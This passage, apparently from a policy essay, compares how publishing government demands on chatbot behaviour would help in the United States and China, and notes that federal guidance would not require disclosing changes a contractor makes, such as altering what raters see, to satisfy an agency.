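How much publication would help also depends on what people can do with the information. American developers can turn down a federal contract or sell the government a separate version of a model. They can comment on draft clauses and go to court, perhaps with compelled-speech claims like xAI's. Voters can also punish an administration they think has gone too far. In China, a company can't offer a chatbot to the public without government review, and the authorities can suspend its service if it breaks the rules. Publication there would also reveal less about what the government wants, since China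 openly requires chatbots to uphold its official values, but it could still show how a particular company applied them.

The American guidance already covers part of what the public would need to know. Under the item on other governments' regulations, an agency could ask a Chinese developer how it had changed its model to satisfy Beijing, or an American developer how it had changed its model to comply with California or EU law. But the answers go to the agency, and the item doesn't cover changes made for the federal government. If the Energy Department told a contractor to correct a bias and the contractor did so by changing which answers its raters saw, nothing in the guidance or the department's clause would require either of them to tell the public.
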